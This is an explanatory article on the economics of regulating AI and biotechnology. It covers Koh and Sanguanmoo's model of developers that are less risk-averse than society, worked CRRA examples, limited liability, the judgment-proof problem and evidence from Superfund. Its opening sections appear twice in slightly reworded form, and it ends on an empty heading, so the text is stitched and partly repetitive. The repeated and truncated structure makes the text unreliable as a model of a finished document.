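# Regulating AI and biotechnology when developers are less risk-averse than society

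## What does it mean for a developer to be less risk-averse than society?

Regulation of new technology covers products and research whose effects nobody can yet foresee. An AI system may speed up medical progress or escape its operators' control, and an engineered microbe may cure a disease or start an epidemic. A firm or laboratory (the developer) decides how far to push the work, within limits set by a public authority (the regulator). Economic models of this problem usually assume that the regulator acts on the preferences of society as a whole.

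A developer and society can disagree about whether to continue with a technology even when they agree on the facts. Suppose both believe there is a nine in ten chance that it is safe. The developer may want to continue while society would rather stop, because the developer minds the risk less. The preference wedge is this difference in willingness to take risk between parties with the same beliefs. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024, revised November 2025), the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo build a theory of regulation around it. They study how a regulator should write its rules when it knows neither how bold the developer is nor what the developer will learn along the way. Their definition of boldness builds on older ideas about choice under uncertainty.

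### Expected utility and risk aversion

Expected utility theory is the prevailing account of how a rational person chooses under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome and a separate probability function that represents how likely things are. To value a risky act, one multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds the results. The rational choice is the act with the highest total. Because the theory separates wants from beliefs, a developer and society can differ in either, and it matters a good deal which one they differ in.

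The shape of a person's utility function describes her attitude to risk. Many people prefer a sure $50 to a coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails, even though the average payoff is the same. In expected utility theory, this is because the second $50 adds less utility than the first, so missing out on the first matters more than winning the second. Such a person's utility curve flattens as money rises, and the more sharply it bends, the more risk-averse she is. Someone whose utility is a straight line cares only about the average payoff and is called risk-neutral.

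A standard family of utility curves describes the bend with one number, gamma (γ). Under constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA, the utility of consuming an amount c is c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or the logarithm of c when γ = 1. The aversion is "relative" because it depends on proportions, so a person with these preferences reacts to a 10% loss in the same way whether she is rich or poor. A higher γ means more caution. Suppose a gamble doubles or halves a person's consumption with equal chances. A risk-neutral person (γ = 0) values it like a sure gain of 25%. At γ = 1 she is indifferent to it. At γ = 1.4 it is as bad as a sure loss of about 9%, and at γ = 2 as bad as a sure loss of 20%.

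Expected utility theory implies that a person who is moderately averse to small bets at every level of wealth must be absurdly averse to large ones, which few people are. A γ measured on modest gambles is therefore a poor guide to anyone's attitude to catastrophe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts risk aversion among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility captures all rational preferences. The values of γ in the later example are illustrations rather than estimates for any real firm or public.

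### A technology that is either safe or dangerous

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's simplified model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which. The developer and the regulator start with the same probability, μ (mu), that it is safe. The developer chooses a level, l, which can represent the amount of research, the extent of deployment or, in a drug trial, the number of people who have taken the drug. A higher level is better for everyone if the technology is safe and worse for everyone if it is dangerous.

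The level can rise but cannot fall. This is a strong assumption, but there are reasons for it. People who have worked out how to build a bomb or a synthetic pathogen cannot unlearn it. Wide adoption can lock a technology in. A company that has released the weights of an AI model (the numbers that make up the trained system) cannot recall them. Where the assumption holds, an overshoot is permanent, so the outcome depends entirely on the choice of where to stop.

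Both parties learn as the work goes on, and the developer learns at least as much as the regulator. The resulting gap in knowledge is a large part of what makes regulation hard, but it is separate from the preference wedge, which is the difference between where the two would stop the work if they had the same information.

### The definition

Let society's utility from a given level in a given state of the world be v, and the developer's be u. Koh and Sanguanmoo call society more risk-averse than the developer if u = g(v) for some increasing, convex function g. Convex means that the curve of g never gets flatter as v increases.

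Because of the "increasing" condition, the developer and society rank all certain outcomes in the same order. If everyone knew that the technology was safe, both would want as much of it as possible, and if everyone knew that it was dangerous, both would want none. Koh and Sanguanmoo noted in a footnote to their September 2024 draft that parties whose preferences agree under full information can still disagree under uncertainty. This kind of disagreement doesn't require a developer who wants harm or a public that dislikes progress, and it exists only while the technology's safety is uncertain.

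The developer is more willing to take risks than society because g is convex. If a gamble's possible gains and losses in society's utility cancel out on average, society is indifferent to it. But g gets steeper as society's utility rises, so it enlarges the gains relative to the losses, and the gamble is break-even or better for the developer. (This is Jensen's inequality: the average of g over a gamble is never lower than g of the average.) The developer therefore accepts every gamble that society would accept in place of a sure thing, and usually some more. So when the two share the same belief and no further news is to come, the developer's preferred level is never below society's.

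The definition is purely comparative, so a developer can meet it and still be cautious by ordinary standards, as long as society is more cautious.

### A worked example

Koh and Sanguanmoo illustrate the wedge with an example adapted from the growth economist Charles Jones. Jones modelled an AI catastrophe as a permanent drop in consumption to zero. Koh and Sanguanmoo instead let the damage grow with the technology's level, so the model covers harms of many sizes. In the simplest version, consumption starts at 1. Raising the technology to level l changes consumption to exp(l) if the technology is safe and exp(−l) if it is dangerous. A level that would triple consumption if the technology is safe would therefore cut it to a third if the technology is dangerous.

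The preferred level follows from weighing one more small step. In the safe state the step raises consumption by a small percentage, and with CRRA utility the gain, multiplied by its probability, is proportional to μ·exp(−(γ−1)l). In the dangerous state the step lowers consumption by the same percentage, and the weighted loss is proportional to (1−μ)·exp((γ−1)l). When γ is above 1, the gain shrinks as l rises, because a person who is already rich gets little from one more percent. The loss grows, because a person who is already poor feels each further percent more. The best place to stop is where the two are equal, and solving for l gives

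l = ln(μ/(1−μ)) / (2(γ−1)).

The numerator is the logarithm of the odds that the technology is safe, and the denominator increases with risk aversion, γ. At μ = 0.9, the odds are nine to one. With these odds, a society with γ = 2 stops at a level of about 1.10, where consumption either triples or falls to a third. A developer with γ = 1.4 stops at about 2.75, where consumption either rises about 15.6-fold or falls to about 6% of what it was.

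With γ = 2, society's utility is −1/c. With γ = 1.4, the developer's utility is −2.5 times (1/c)^0.4, which is an increasing, convex function of society's utility with slope c^0.6. At society's stopping point, the gain and the loss from one more step exactly balance for society. The developer multiplies that gain by 3^0.6, or about 1.93, and that loss by (1/3)^0.6, or about 0.52, so the gain is worth almost four times the loss to the developer.

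We can measure how bad the developer's choice is for society by finding the sure level of consumption that society would consider equally good. The table gives this level for four possible developers, all with the belief μ = 0.9. The first is as cautious as society. Koh and Sanguanmoo use the values 1.6 and 1.4 in an example of their own.

| Developer's γ | Level it prefers | Consumption if safe | Consumption if dangerous | Sure consumption that a society with γ = 2 finds equally good |
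|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.10 | 3.0 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 1.6 | 1.83 | 6.2 | 0.16 | 1.30 |
| 1.4 | 2.75 | 15.6 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| 1.2 | 5.49 | 243 | 0.004 | 0.04 |

If a developer with γ = 1.6 makes the decision, society is worse off than it could be but still better off than with no technology. If the developer has γ = 1.4, society is worse off than with no technology, and the gamble is as bad for it as a certain loss of 38% of its consumption. That developer values the same gamble as highly as a certain 3.6-fold rise in consumption. Society breaks even at a level of about 2.20, where consumption would either rise ninefold or fall to a ninth. Above that level, society would prefer to have no technology.

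These numbers come from an extreme example. Few technologies multiply consumption by fifteen, and the formula sets no upper limit on the level. But the pattern does not depend on the exact values. As γ falls towards 1, the preferred level rises towards infinity, so a seemingly modest difference in γ can separate a sensible gamble from a ruinous one.

In this example, the wedge has no effect when μ is one half or less. The formula then gives zero or a negative number, so both parties choose to build nothing, whatever their γ (so long as it is above 1). In this version of the model, the developer and society therefore disagree only about when to stop, not about whether to begin.

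### Disagreement about probabilities

People who argue about a risky technology often hold quite different beliefs about how safe it is, and this can produce the same behaviour as a wedge in risk aversion. Inverting the formula gives the lowest probability of safety that can justify a given level. To go as far as 2.75, the developer with γ = 1.4 must think the technology at least 90% likely to be safe, while a society with γ = 2 must think it at least 99.6% likely. Someone who saw a developer stop at 2.75 could not tell from that alone whether it was less risk-averse and saw a one in ten chance of disaster, or more risk-averse and saw a one in 244 chance.

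Differences in belief can easily have a larger effect than differences in risk aversion. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey of experts and forecasters on the tail risks of AI in which the 25th and 75th percentiles differ by a factor of about 100. If two parties both have γ = 2, but one puts the chance of danger at 10% and the other at 0.1%, the first stops at 1.10 and the second at about 3.45. This gap is wider than the one between the cautious society and the bold developer above. Differences in risk aversion may therefore not fully explain why a laboratory's leaders and their critics disagree about how far to go.

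Shared evidence distinguishes a difference in beliefs from a difference in preferences. If parties differ only in their beliefs, openly debating shared test results should bring them closer together until they make the same choice. If they differ in their preferences, that difference remains. In the example, the developer with γ = 1.4 wants to go two and a half times as far as society at every shared belief above one half. Good news widens the gap. When both become 99% confident, society's preferred level rises from 1.10 to 2.30, and the developer's from 2.75 to 5.74. They would want the same thing only if both became certain that the technology was safe, or if their shared belief fell to one half or lower, where neither wants to build anything.

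### Impatience

A developer may also be more impatient than society. For example, a biotechnology start-up with eighteen months of money left might release a product this year when society would have waited until next year. Its managers might dislike a disaster as much as anyone and be content with the same final scale, but give less weight to next year's benefits than society does. They would be in the same hurry if the product were known to be harmless, whereas a developer that was only less risk-averse would then agree with society about when to release it.

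*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) separates lower risk aversion from impatience in a dynamic model. The developer learns about danger both by scaling the technology up and by waiting while knowledge accumulates. Waiting delays the gains, but it keeps the level of the technology low in case bad news arrives, which is valuable because the level cannot be reduced later. The developer and the regulator discount the future at the same rate, so neither is more impatient. They still conflict because the developer's utility is a convex function of society's, which makes the developer less risk-averse.

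Impatience need not have the same effect as a greater appetite for risk. In an appendix to *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo compare patience with appetite for risk in problems where a decision-maker keeps trying an uncertain option whose rewards arrive over time. In those problems, a less patient decision-maker stops experimenting sooner. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that impatience plays a small part in an illustrative model of three competing AI laboratories, though that result depends on the speed and danger he assumes.

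### Overconfidence

Overconfidence is an error of belief. Suppose a gene-editing laboratory runs twenty clean tests and concludes that its product is 99.6% likely to be safe, when the evidence supports only 90%. Even with society's preferences (γ = 2), the laboratory would go on to 2.75, the same level as the bold developer. Showing its scientists the flaw in their reasoning would bring them back to 1.10, but the bold developer has made no mistake to correct.

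A developer can also be overconfident about what it will learn later. If it expects clear warning signs, it can see little risk in the next step, since it plans to stop if the news is bad. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued that gradual release and learning from experience are the best way to make an AI system safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo contrast this with the view of some computer scientists that safety tests on sufficiently capable AI agents will probably be either dangerous or uninformative. The two views differ on how informative future evidence will be, and a person can hold either one whatever their attitude to risk.

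Correcting this second error would not close the gap between the developer and society. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their analysis to developers that misjudge what they will learn, are pessimistic about it, or ignore future learning and choose the level that is best given their current beliefs. Society is not protected even when a developer expects to learn little, because at each step the developer can still judge the risk worth taking given what it already knows. I would not rely on any one of these types being realistic, but the direction of the result is clear.

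## What does it mean for a developer to be less risk-averse than society?

Regulation of new technology covers products and research whose effects nobody can yet foresee. An AI system may speed up medical progress or escape its operators' control, and an engineered microbe may cure a disease or start an epidemic. A firm or laboratory (the developer) decides how far to push the work, within limits set by a public authority (the regulator). In economic models, the regulator usually acts on society's preferences.

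A developer and society can disagree about whether to continue with a technology even when they agree on every fact. Suppose both think it has a 90% chance of being safe. The developer may want to continue while society would rather stop, simply because the developer is less risk-averse. This difference in risk aversion between parties with the same beliefs is the preference wedge. *Robust Technology Regulation*, by the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024, revised November 2025), builds a theory of regulation around it. Koh and Sanguanmoo study how a regulator should write rules without knowing how risk-averse the developer is or what the developer will learn along the way. Their definition of "less risk-averse" rests on older ideas about choice under uncertainty.

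### Expected utility and risk aversion

Expected utility theory is the prevailing account of how a rational person chooses when she does not know what will happen. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains, a utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and a separate probability function represents how likely each outcome is. The value of a risky act is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability, and the rational choice is the act with the highest total. Because the theory separates wants from beliefs, a developer and society can disagree about how desirable the outcomes are or about how likely they are, and it matters a good deal which kind of disagreement they have.

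Economists represent a person's attitude to risk by the shape of her utility function. Many people would take a sure $50 over a coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails, even though the average payoff is the same. In expected utility theory, this is because the second $50 adds less utility than the first, so the chance of missing the first outweighs the chance of winning the second. On a graph, such a person's utility flattens as money rises, and the more sharply it bends, the more risk-averse she is. A risk-neutral person's utility is a straight line, so she cares only about the average payoff.

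A standard family of utility curves describes the bend with one number, gamma (γ). Under constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA, the utility of consuming an amount c is c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or the logarithm of c when γ equals 1. Risk aversion is constant in the "relative" sense that a person reacts to a 10% loss in the same way whether she is rich or poor. A higher γ means more caution. For a risk-neutral person (γ = 0), a gamble that doubles or halves her consumption with equal chances is as good as a sure gain of 25%. At γ = 1, the same gamble is equivalent to no change. At γ = 1.4 it is as bad as a sure loss of about 9%, and at γ = 2 it is as bad as a sure loss of 20%.

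The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts risk aversion among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility captures all rational preferences. The theory implies that someone who is moderately averse to small bets at every level of wealth must be implausibly averse to large ones. A γ measured on modest gambles is therefore a poor guide to anyone's attitude to catastrophe, and the values of γ in the later example are illustrations, not estimates for any real firm or public.

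### A technology that is either safe or dangerous

Koh and Sanguanmoo model a technology that is either safe or dangerous, and nobody knows which. The developer and the regulator start with the same estimate, μ (mu), of the probability that it is safe. The developer chooses a level, l, which can represent the amount of research, the extent of deployment or, in a drug trial, the number of people who have taken the drug. A higher level is better for everyone if the technology is safe and worse for everyone if it is dangerous.

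The level can rise but cannot fall. This is a strong assumption, but there are several reasons for it. People who have worked out how to build a bomb or a synthetic pathogen cannot unlearn it. Wide adoption can lock a technology in. A company that has released the weights of an AI model (the numbers that make up the trained system) cannot recall them. Where the assumption holds, an overshoot is permanent, so the choice of where to stop matters a great deal.

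Both parties learn as the work goes on, and the developer learns at least as much as the regulator. The resulting gap in knowledge is a large part of what makes regulation hard, but it is separate from the preference wedge, which is the difference between where the two parties would stop if they had the same information.

### The definition

Let v be society's utility from a given level in a given state of the world, and let u be the developer's. Koh and Sanguanmoo call society more risk-averse than the developer if u = g(v) for some increasing and convex function g, meaning that the curve of g never gets flatter as it rises.

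"Increasing" means that the developer and society rank all certain outcomes in the same order. Both would want as much of the technology as possible if they knew it was safe, and none if they knew it was dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo note in a footnote to their September 2024 draft that parties whose preferences agree under full information can still disagree under uncertainty. This kind of disagreement can arise even if the developer doesn't want harm and the public doesn't dislike progress, but it exists only while nobody is sure whether the technology is safe.

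The developer is less risk-averse than society because g is convex. If the possible gains and losses in society's utility from a gamble cancel out on average, society is indifferent to it. Since g is steeper at higher levels of utility, it stretches the gains relative to the losses, so the developer at least breaks even on the same gamble. (By Jensen's inequality, the average of g over a gamble is never lower than g of the average.) The developer therefore accepts every gamble that society would accept in place of a sure thing, and usually some more. So if the two share the same belief and no further news is to come, the developer's preferred level is never below society's.

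The definition is purely comparative, so a developer can meet it and still be cautious by ordinary standards, as long as society is more cautious.

### A worked example

Koh and Sanguanmoo illustrate the wedge with an example adapted from the growth economist Charles Jones. Jones modelled an AI catastrophe as a permanent drop in consumption to zero. Koh and Sanguanmoo instead let the damage grow with the technology's level, so their model covers harms of many sizes. In the simplest version, consumption starts at 1, and pushing the technology to level l changes it to exp(l) if the technology is safe and exp(−l) if it is dangerous. A level that would triple consumption if the technology is safe would cut it to a third if it is dangerous.

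The preferred level follows from weighing one more small step. In the safe state the step raises consumption by a small percentage, and with CRRA utility the gain, multiplied by its probability, is proportional to μ·exp(−(γ−1)l). In the dangerous state the step lowers consumption by the same percentage, and the weighted loss is proportional to (1−μ)·exp((γ−1)l). When γ is above 1, the gain shrinks as l rises, because a person who is already rich gets little from one more percent. The loss grows, because a person who is already poor feels each further percent more. The best place to stop is where the two are equal, and solving for l gives

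l = ln(μ/(1−μ)) / (2(γ−1)).

The numerator is the logarithm of the odds that the technology is safe, and the denominator increases with risk aversion, γ. At μ = 0.9, the odds are nine to one. A society with γ = 2 stops at a level of about 1.10, where consumption either triples or falls to a third. At the same odds, a developer with γ = 1.4 stops at about 2.75, where consumption either rises about 15.6-fold or falls to about 6% of what it was.

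With γ = 2, society's utility is −1/c. With γ = 1.4, the developer's is −2.5 times (1/c)^0.4, which is an increasing and convex function of society's, with slope c^0.6. Society stops where the gain and the loss from one more step balance. At that point, the developer multiplies the gain by 3^0.6, or about 1.93, and the loss by (1/3)^0.6, or about 0.52. The developer therefore still wants to take the next step, because it values the gain at almost four times the loss.

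One way to measure how bad the developer's choice is for society is to find the sure level of consumption that society would consider equally good. The table gives this level for four possible developers, all with the belief μ = 0.9. The first is exactly as risk-averse as society. The values 1.6 and 1.4 also appear in one of Koh and Sanguanmoo's calculations.

| Developer's γ | Level it prefers | Consumption if safe | Consumption if dangerous | Sure consumption that a society with γ = 2 finds equally good |
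|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.10 | 3.0 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 1.6 | 1.83 | 6.2 | 0.16 | 1.30 |
| 1.4 | 2.75 | 15.6 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| 1.2 | 5.49 | 243 | 0.004 | 0.04 |

With a developer at γ = 1.6 in charge, society is worse off than it could be but still better off than with no technology. With a developer at γ = 1.4, society is worse off than with no technology, and the gamble is as bad for it as a certain loss of 38% of its consumption. The developer values the same gamble as highly as a certain 3.6-fold rise in consumption. Society breaks even at a level of about 2.20, where consumption would either rise ninefold or fall to a ninth. Beyond that level, it would prefer to have no technology.

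The numbers come from an extreme example. Few technologies multiply consumption by fifteen, and the formula sets no upper limit on the level. The pattern does not depend on these exact values, though. The preferred level grows without limit as γ falls towards 1, so a seemingly small difference in γ can turn a sensible gamble into a ruinous one.

The wedge has no effect when μ is one half or less. The formula then gives zero or a negative number, and both parties choose to build nothing, whatever their γ (so long as it is above 1). In this version of the model, the developer and society disagree only about when to stop, not about whether to begin.

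### Disagreement, impatience and overconfidence

People who argue about a risky technology often hold different beliefs about its safety, and this can produce the same behaviour as a wedge in risk aversion. Rearranged, the formula gives the lowest probability of safety that can justify a given level. To go as far as 2.75, a developer with γ = 1.4 must think the technology is 90% likely to be safe, while a society with γ = 2 must think it is 99.6% likely. If a developer stops at 2.75, an observer cannot tell from that alone whether it has γ = 1.4 and sees a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, or has γ = 2 and sees a 1 in 244 chance.

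Differences in belief can easily have a larger effect than differences in risk aversion. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite work on the tail risks of AI in which the 25th and 75th percentiles of expert and forecaster opinion differ by a factor of about 100. Suppose two parties both have γ = 2, but one puts the chance of danger at 10% and the other at 0.1%. The first stops at 1.10 and the second at about 3.45, a wider gap than the one between the cautious society and the bold developer above. So when a laboratory's leaders and their critics disagree about how far to go, it would be rash to attribute the disagreement entirely to different attitudes to risk.

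Sharing evidence distinguishes a difference in beliefs from a difference in risk aversion. If parties differ only in their beliefs, shared test results should bring them closer together until they make the same choice. A difference in risk aversion remains even when their beliefs match. In the example, the developer with γ = 1.4 wants to go two and a half times as far as society at every shared belief above one half. Good news widens the gap. When both become 99% confident, society's preferred level rises from 1.10 to 2.30, and the developer's from 2.75 to 5.74. They would want the same thing only if both became certain that the technology was safe, or if bad news lowered their shared belief to one half or below, where neither wants to build anything.

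A developer may also be more impatient than society. A biotechnology start-up with eighteen months of money left might release a product this year when society would have waited until next. Its managers might dislike a disaster as much as anyone and want the same final scale, but give less weight to next year's benefits. They would still want to release early if everyone knew the product was harmless, whereas a developer that differed from society only in being less risk-averse would then agree with society about when to release it.

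*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) separates impatience from lower risk aversion in a dynamic model. The developer learns about danger by scaling the technology up and by waiting while knowledge accumulates. Waiting delays the gains, but it also keeps the technology's level low in case bad news arrives, which is valuable because the level cannot come down again. The developer and regulator discount the future at the same rate, so neither is more impatient. The developer's utility is still a convex function of society's, and the developer and regulator still conflict.

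Impatience need not have the same effect as an appetite for risk. In an appendix to *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo compare the two in problems where a decision-maker keeps trying an uncertain option whose rewards arrive over time. In those problems, the less patient party stops experimenting sooner. Impatience may also be a minor motive among AI companies. In the illustrative model in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), discounting and the danger that each laboratory ignores together account for less than a tenth of the incentive to hurry, though that share depends on the speed and danger that Gan assumes.

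Finally, overconfidence is an error of belief. Suppose a gene-editing laboratory has run twenty clean tests and concludes that its product is 99.6% likely to be safe, when the evidence supports only 90%. Even with society's preferences (γ = 2), it would proceed to a level of 2.75, the same as the bold developer. If someone showed its scientists the flaw in their reasoning, they would return to 1.10. The bold developer's choice can't be corrected this way because it doesn't rest on a mistake.

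A developer can also be overconfident about what it will learn later. If it expects clear warning signs, it can see little risk in taking the next step, since it plans to stop if they appear. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has argued that gradual release and learning from experience are the best way to make an AI system safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo also cite computer scientists who think safety tests on sufficiently capable AI agents will probably be either dangerous or uninformative. Altman and these scientists disagree about how much future evidence will reveal, and a person with any attitude to risk could take either side.

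Correcting this second error would not close the gap between developers and society. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their analysis to developers that misjudge what they will learn, fear the worst about it, or ignore future learning and choose the best level for their present beliefs. They conclude that modest expectations about future evidence are not enough to protect society, because in the worst case the developer finds each step worth taking based on what it already knows.

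### Temperament and incentives

Taken literally, a lower γ means that the developer's managers are temperamentally less averse to risk, and a field that rewards daring may well attract such people. But the same convex function can also describe a developer whose managers are as cautious as everyone else but face different incentives. The developer may bear only part of the harm, keep an outsized share of the gains, or be racing against rivals.

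To distinguish the two cases, suppose the developer's chief executive became the regulator, with the same information and the same μ. If the wedge came from her temperament, she would still tolerate more risk than society does and would write lax rules. If it came from the developer's incentives, she would now accept only as much risk as society would.

Laboratory evidence suggests that incentives can lead people to take large risks even if they aren't unusually risk-tolerant. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race could choose a faster but unsafe way of developing AI. They chose it frequently in every version of the game, including the one in which the private risk could reach 0.9. The researchers attributed this to the unsafe option's advantage in speed and payoff. Their statistical models also included participants'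 risk preferences, which helps separate the effect of temperament from that of the situation. However, the participants were individuals playing an idealised game, so the experiment doesn't show how much of a real developer's risk-taking is due to incentives.

The origin of the wedge does not affect Koh and Sanguanmoo's mathematics, because temperament and incentives enter through the same function g. It matters a great deal, however, to a regulator choosing a remedy. If incentives created the wedge, a rule that changes what the developer stands to lose or win can shrink it. Such a rule will not change a developer's temperament, so a regulator facing a developer that is bold by temperament has to restrain its choices more directly.

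## Why does a developer bear only part of the harm, and can liability and insurance correct that?

Liability law aims to change a developer's incentives by making it pay for the harm it causes. Economists call a harm or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker an externality, and making the decision-maker bear it is called internalising it. But developers rarely pay for all the harm they cause. Some harms never lead to a claim, and when one does, claimants cannot collect more than the company owns. These two problems distort a developer's choices in different ways and need different remedies.

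### Counting only a fraction of the harm

If a software fault costs a million people $100 each, the damage comes to $100 million, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $100. Delay also reduces the liability a developer takes into account. A firm that discounts the future at 10% a year values a dollar of damages due in twenty years at 15 cents. Other harms are hard to trace. A fraud victim may never learn which AI model wrote the message that fooled her. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds many documented cases of AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail but little systematic data on how common or severe they are. If courts connect only one harm in five to the developer responsible, that developer expects to pay 20 cents for each dollar of harm.

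Koh and Sanguanmoo represent all this with a fraction, alpha (α). The developer values good outcomes as society does, but counts only α of society's loss when the technology turns out to be dangerous. On a graph of the developer's utility against society's, the line has slope α to the left of zero and slope 1 to the right. Because the slope rises at zero, the curve is convex, which is enough to meet the definition of a less risk-averse developer.

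The earlier worked example shows how much this matters. Society has γ = 2, and consumption starts at 1. If we set its utility at zero when there is no technology, level l gives it 1 − exp(−l) if the technology is safe and 1 − exp(l) if it is dangerous. A developer that counts a fraction α of the loss weighs the second term by α, and its preferred level becomes

l = ½ · ln(μ/(α(1−μ))).

A developer that counts only a tenth of the harm therefore acts as if the odds of safety were ten times higher. If the true probability of safety is 90%, or odds of nine to one, it acts like a developer that counts all the harm but believes the odds are ninety to one. The table shows the result for several values of α.

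| Fraction of harm counted (α) | Level the developer prefers | Consumption if safe | Consumption if dangerous | Sure consumption that society finds equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 3.0 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.45 | 4.2 | 0.24 | 1.57 |
| 0.25 | 1.79 | 6.0 | 0.17 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 2.25 | 9.5 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 3.40 | 30 | 0.03 | 0.33 |

A developer that ignores half the harm does society only modest damage. Society breaks even when the developer counts one-ninth of the harm (α = 1/9), and would be better off without the technology if the developer counts less.

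When the developer and society differ only in their risk aversion, γ, neither wants to start work on a technology that is as likely to be dangerous as safe. But a developer that counts only a fraction α of the harm starts whenever the probability that the technology is safe, μ, is above α/(1+α). With α = 0.1 that threshold is about 9%, so the developer would start work on a technology with a 90% chance of being dangerous.

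If victims recover a fifth of their losses on average, courts can in principle multiply damages by five so that the developer expects to pay for the whole harm. This works only if the developer can afford the multiplied damages.

### Losses that stop at bankruptcy

A company can lose no more than it owns, and limited liability protects its shareholders' other wealth. A company with $10 billion loses $5 billion if it causes $5 billion of harm, but it loses $10 billion whether it causes $20 billion of harm or $1 trillion. On a graph of the company's payoff against society's, the line is flat for outcomes bad enough to bankrupt the company and then rises with slope 1, so it is also convex.

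Koh and Sanguanmoo give limited liability as one reason why a developer might count only a fraction of the harm, but that fraction isn't constant, because limited liability caps the developer's losses. With a constant fraction, the developer would pay part of every extra dollar of harm, whereas with a cap it pays for all the harm up to the cap and none beyond it. A company worth $10 billion therefore counts half of a $20 billion harm, a tenth of a $100 billion harm and a hundredth of a $1 trillion harm, so liability becomes less effective as the potential harm grows.

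In the worked example, the ceiling on the developer's losses creates a threshold at which its behavior changes abruptly. Stopping at society's preferred level of 1.10 is worth 0.4 units of utility to the developer. Continuing without limit is worth nearly 0.9 − 0.1A, where A is the largest loss of utility that the developer can suffer. If A is below 5, which means that the developer's losses stop growing before its consumption has fallen to a sixth of its starting level, the developer does better by never stopping. If A is above 5, it stops exactly where society would. A large dividend or a bad year could therefore move the developer from one behavior to the other.

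### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call someone who cannot pay a court's award in full "judgment-proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that a person with assets of $30,000 treats an accident with $100,000 of liability exactly like one with $30,000 of liability. This distorts both the decision whether to engage in a risky activity and the decision about how much care to take. In his example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then spend too little on safety.

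Suppose an AI or biotechnology firm has $10 billion in assets and a product with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A $0.5 billion precaution would cut that chance to 0.2%, which would reduce expected harm by $0.8 billion (0.8% of $100 billion), more than the precaution costs. But the firm can lose only its $10 billion, so the precaution would reduce its own expected loss by $0.08 billion. The firm would not buy it, even if the law made the firm liable for all the harm. It would need assets of $62.5 billion for the precaution to be worth buying.

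The firm will also launch too readily. Without the precaution, it expects to lose $0.1 billion, so it will launch for any larger profit, even though society expects to lose $1 billion. With the precaution, the project would be worthwhile for society if it created more than $0.7 billion, enough to cover $0.5 billion for the precaution and $0.2 billion in remaining expected harm. This holds even if the firm is risk-neutral, weighing only expected profits and losses.

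The firm pays for safety with money it might lose in an accident anyway. After spending $0.5 billion, it has $9.5 billion left to lose, so the precaution saves it $0.081 billion instead of $0.08 billion. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that this makes care effectively cheaper and that, in theory, a poor firm could take too much care. The effect is slight when accidents are unlikely.

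The figures so far assume strict liability, under which the firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take due care. Shavell shows that this gives a judgment-proof firm a stronger reason to be careful, because due care removes its liability instead of only making an accident less likely. If a court would regard the precaution above as due care, a firm with $10 billion would save its entire expected liability of $0.1 billion by buying it. That is still too little to justify the purchase, but the precaution would be worth buying for a firm with $50 billion, whereas under strict liability the firm would need $62.5 billion.

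Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes due care pays no damages for the accidents that still happen, so it has too little reason to ask whether the project is worth doing. The court must also know what due care is, and for a new kind of AI system or engineered organism there may be no settled practice to compare with.

### What polluters did when liability weakened

Toxic waste offers a test of whether companies respond this way. Under the American Superfund law of 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency can make polluters pay to clean up contaminated sites, at an average of $43 million per site. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) mentions far larger claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three companies filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered a fraction of what it claimed.

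Akey and Appel study a Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*, that made it harder to hold a parent company liable for an insolvent subsidiary's cleanup costs. Before the decision, some regional courts held parents liable if they could control the subsidiary. Other courts already used a narrower test, so the decision changed little for plants in those courts' regions. Akey and Appel compared how emissions changed in the two sets of regions. They also compared each plant with others that had the same parent and with others that used the same chemicals. The sample covered 6,953 parent companies.

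Over the following five years, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic emissions to the ground by about 5–9% relative to the others. They also did 15–17% less to reduce pollution through changes to the production process, such as modifying equipment. Output and employment did not measurably change, so the companies were taking less care over the same amount of activity. Akey and Appel suggest that output held steady because the costs of cleanup and pollution control are often fixed and so have little effect on how much a plant produces.

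The increase was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, as one would expect if the ceiling on losses caused it. It was also driven by firms whose executives earned more when the share price was more volatile. This is fairly good evidence that legal incentives affect how much care companies take. But the study measures the effect of somewhat more protection for parent companies, not of limited liability as a whole. Routine pollution is also very different from a single catastrophe, so the 5–9% figure can't be used to estimate how much extra risk an AI laboratory would take.

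### Making someone richer responsible

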